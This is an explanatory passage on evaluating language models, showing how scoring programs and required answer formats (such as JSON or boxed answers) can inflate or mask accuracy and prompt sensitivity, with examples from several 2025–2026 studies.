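It also matters whether the variant still asks for a bare label. If the rewording dropped that requirement, a full sentence is a reasonable reply, and the tester has changed the task without changing the success check. If the variant keeps the requirement, a model that replies with a full sentence has broken a formatting instruction. This is a failure for someone whose software needs the label, but it does not show that the model misunderstood the question.

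*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had to answer school mathematics problems in JSON. The model put formatting marks around the JSON, so the scoring program could not read any of its 1,319 replies, even those with correct answers. Explicitly telling the model to leave out the marks raised its score from 0% to about 80% on a separate set of problems.

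The clearest way to isolate a scoring fault is to keep the same replies and change only the scoring program. *FAER* (2026) did this with 512 replies to each of two prompts, one with an added suffix.

| Scoring program | Original prompt | Prompt with suffix | Apparent effect of the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 77.3% | 84.6% | +7.2 points |
| New | 85.7% | 85.0% | −0.8 points |

The suffix appears to make the model much more accurate with the old program, but the benefit disappears with the new one. The suffix had therefore mainly made the answers easier to extract. Some answers did change with the suffix, 27 from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong.

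Scoring can exaggerate sensitivity to wording in the same way. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions and the answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under a common scoring method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

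Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Their results support this for average scores but less well for individual answers. When people checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many real changes therefore remained after better scoring removed a large false effect. A language-model judge is not always necessary, since a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced almost the same stability on mathematics problems.

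Format failures still affect larger and newer models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (November 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 122B usually gave a direct answer without the box that the prompt requested. The researchers therefore used a scoring program that could also read bare answers. Some format failures also damage the content. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming problems by inserting spaces, models copied the broken words into their code, which kept the intended logic but would not run.

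The required format can also affect which answer a model chooses. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (October 2026) tested decisions about requests that may leave a user's preferences unclear. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 76.67% to 98.33% on the same tasks when the prompt explicitly required JSON. The model's decisions improved, so a more tolerant scoring program could not have produced the gain. A tester who paraphrases a question and changes the required format at the same time therefore cannot attribute a change in accuracy to the paraphrase.

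Counting each kind of outcome separately makes such results easier to interpret. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tests small models that turn pizza orders into structured data, and it separates correct replies, unreadable replies, refusals and replies that are readable but wrong. Software can retry an unreadable order or pass it to a person, but it sends a readable wrong order to the kitchen.
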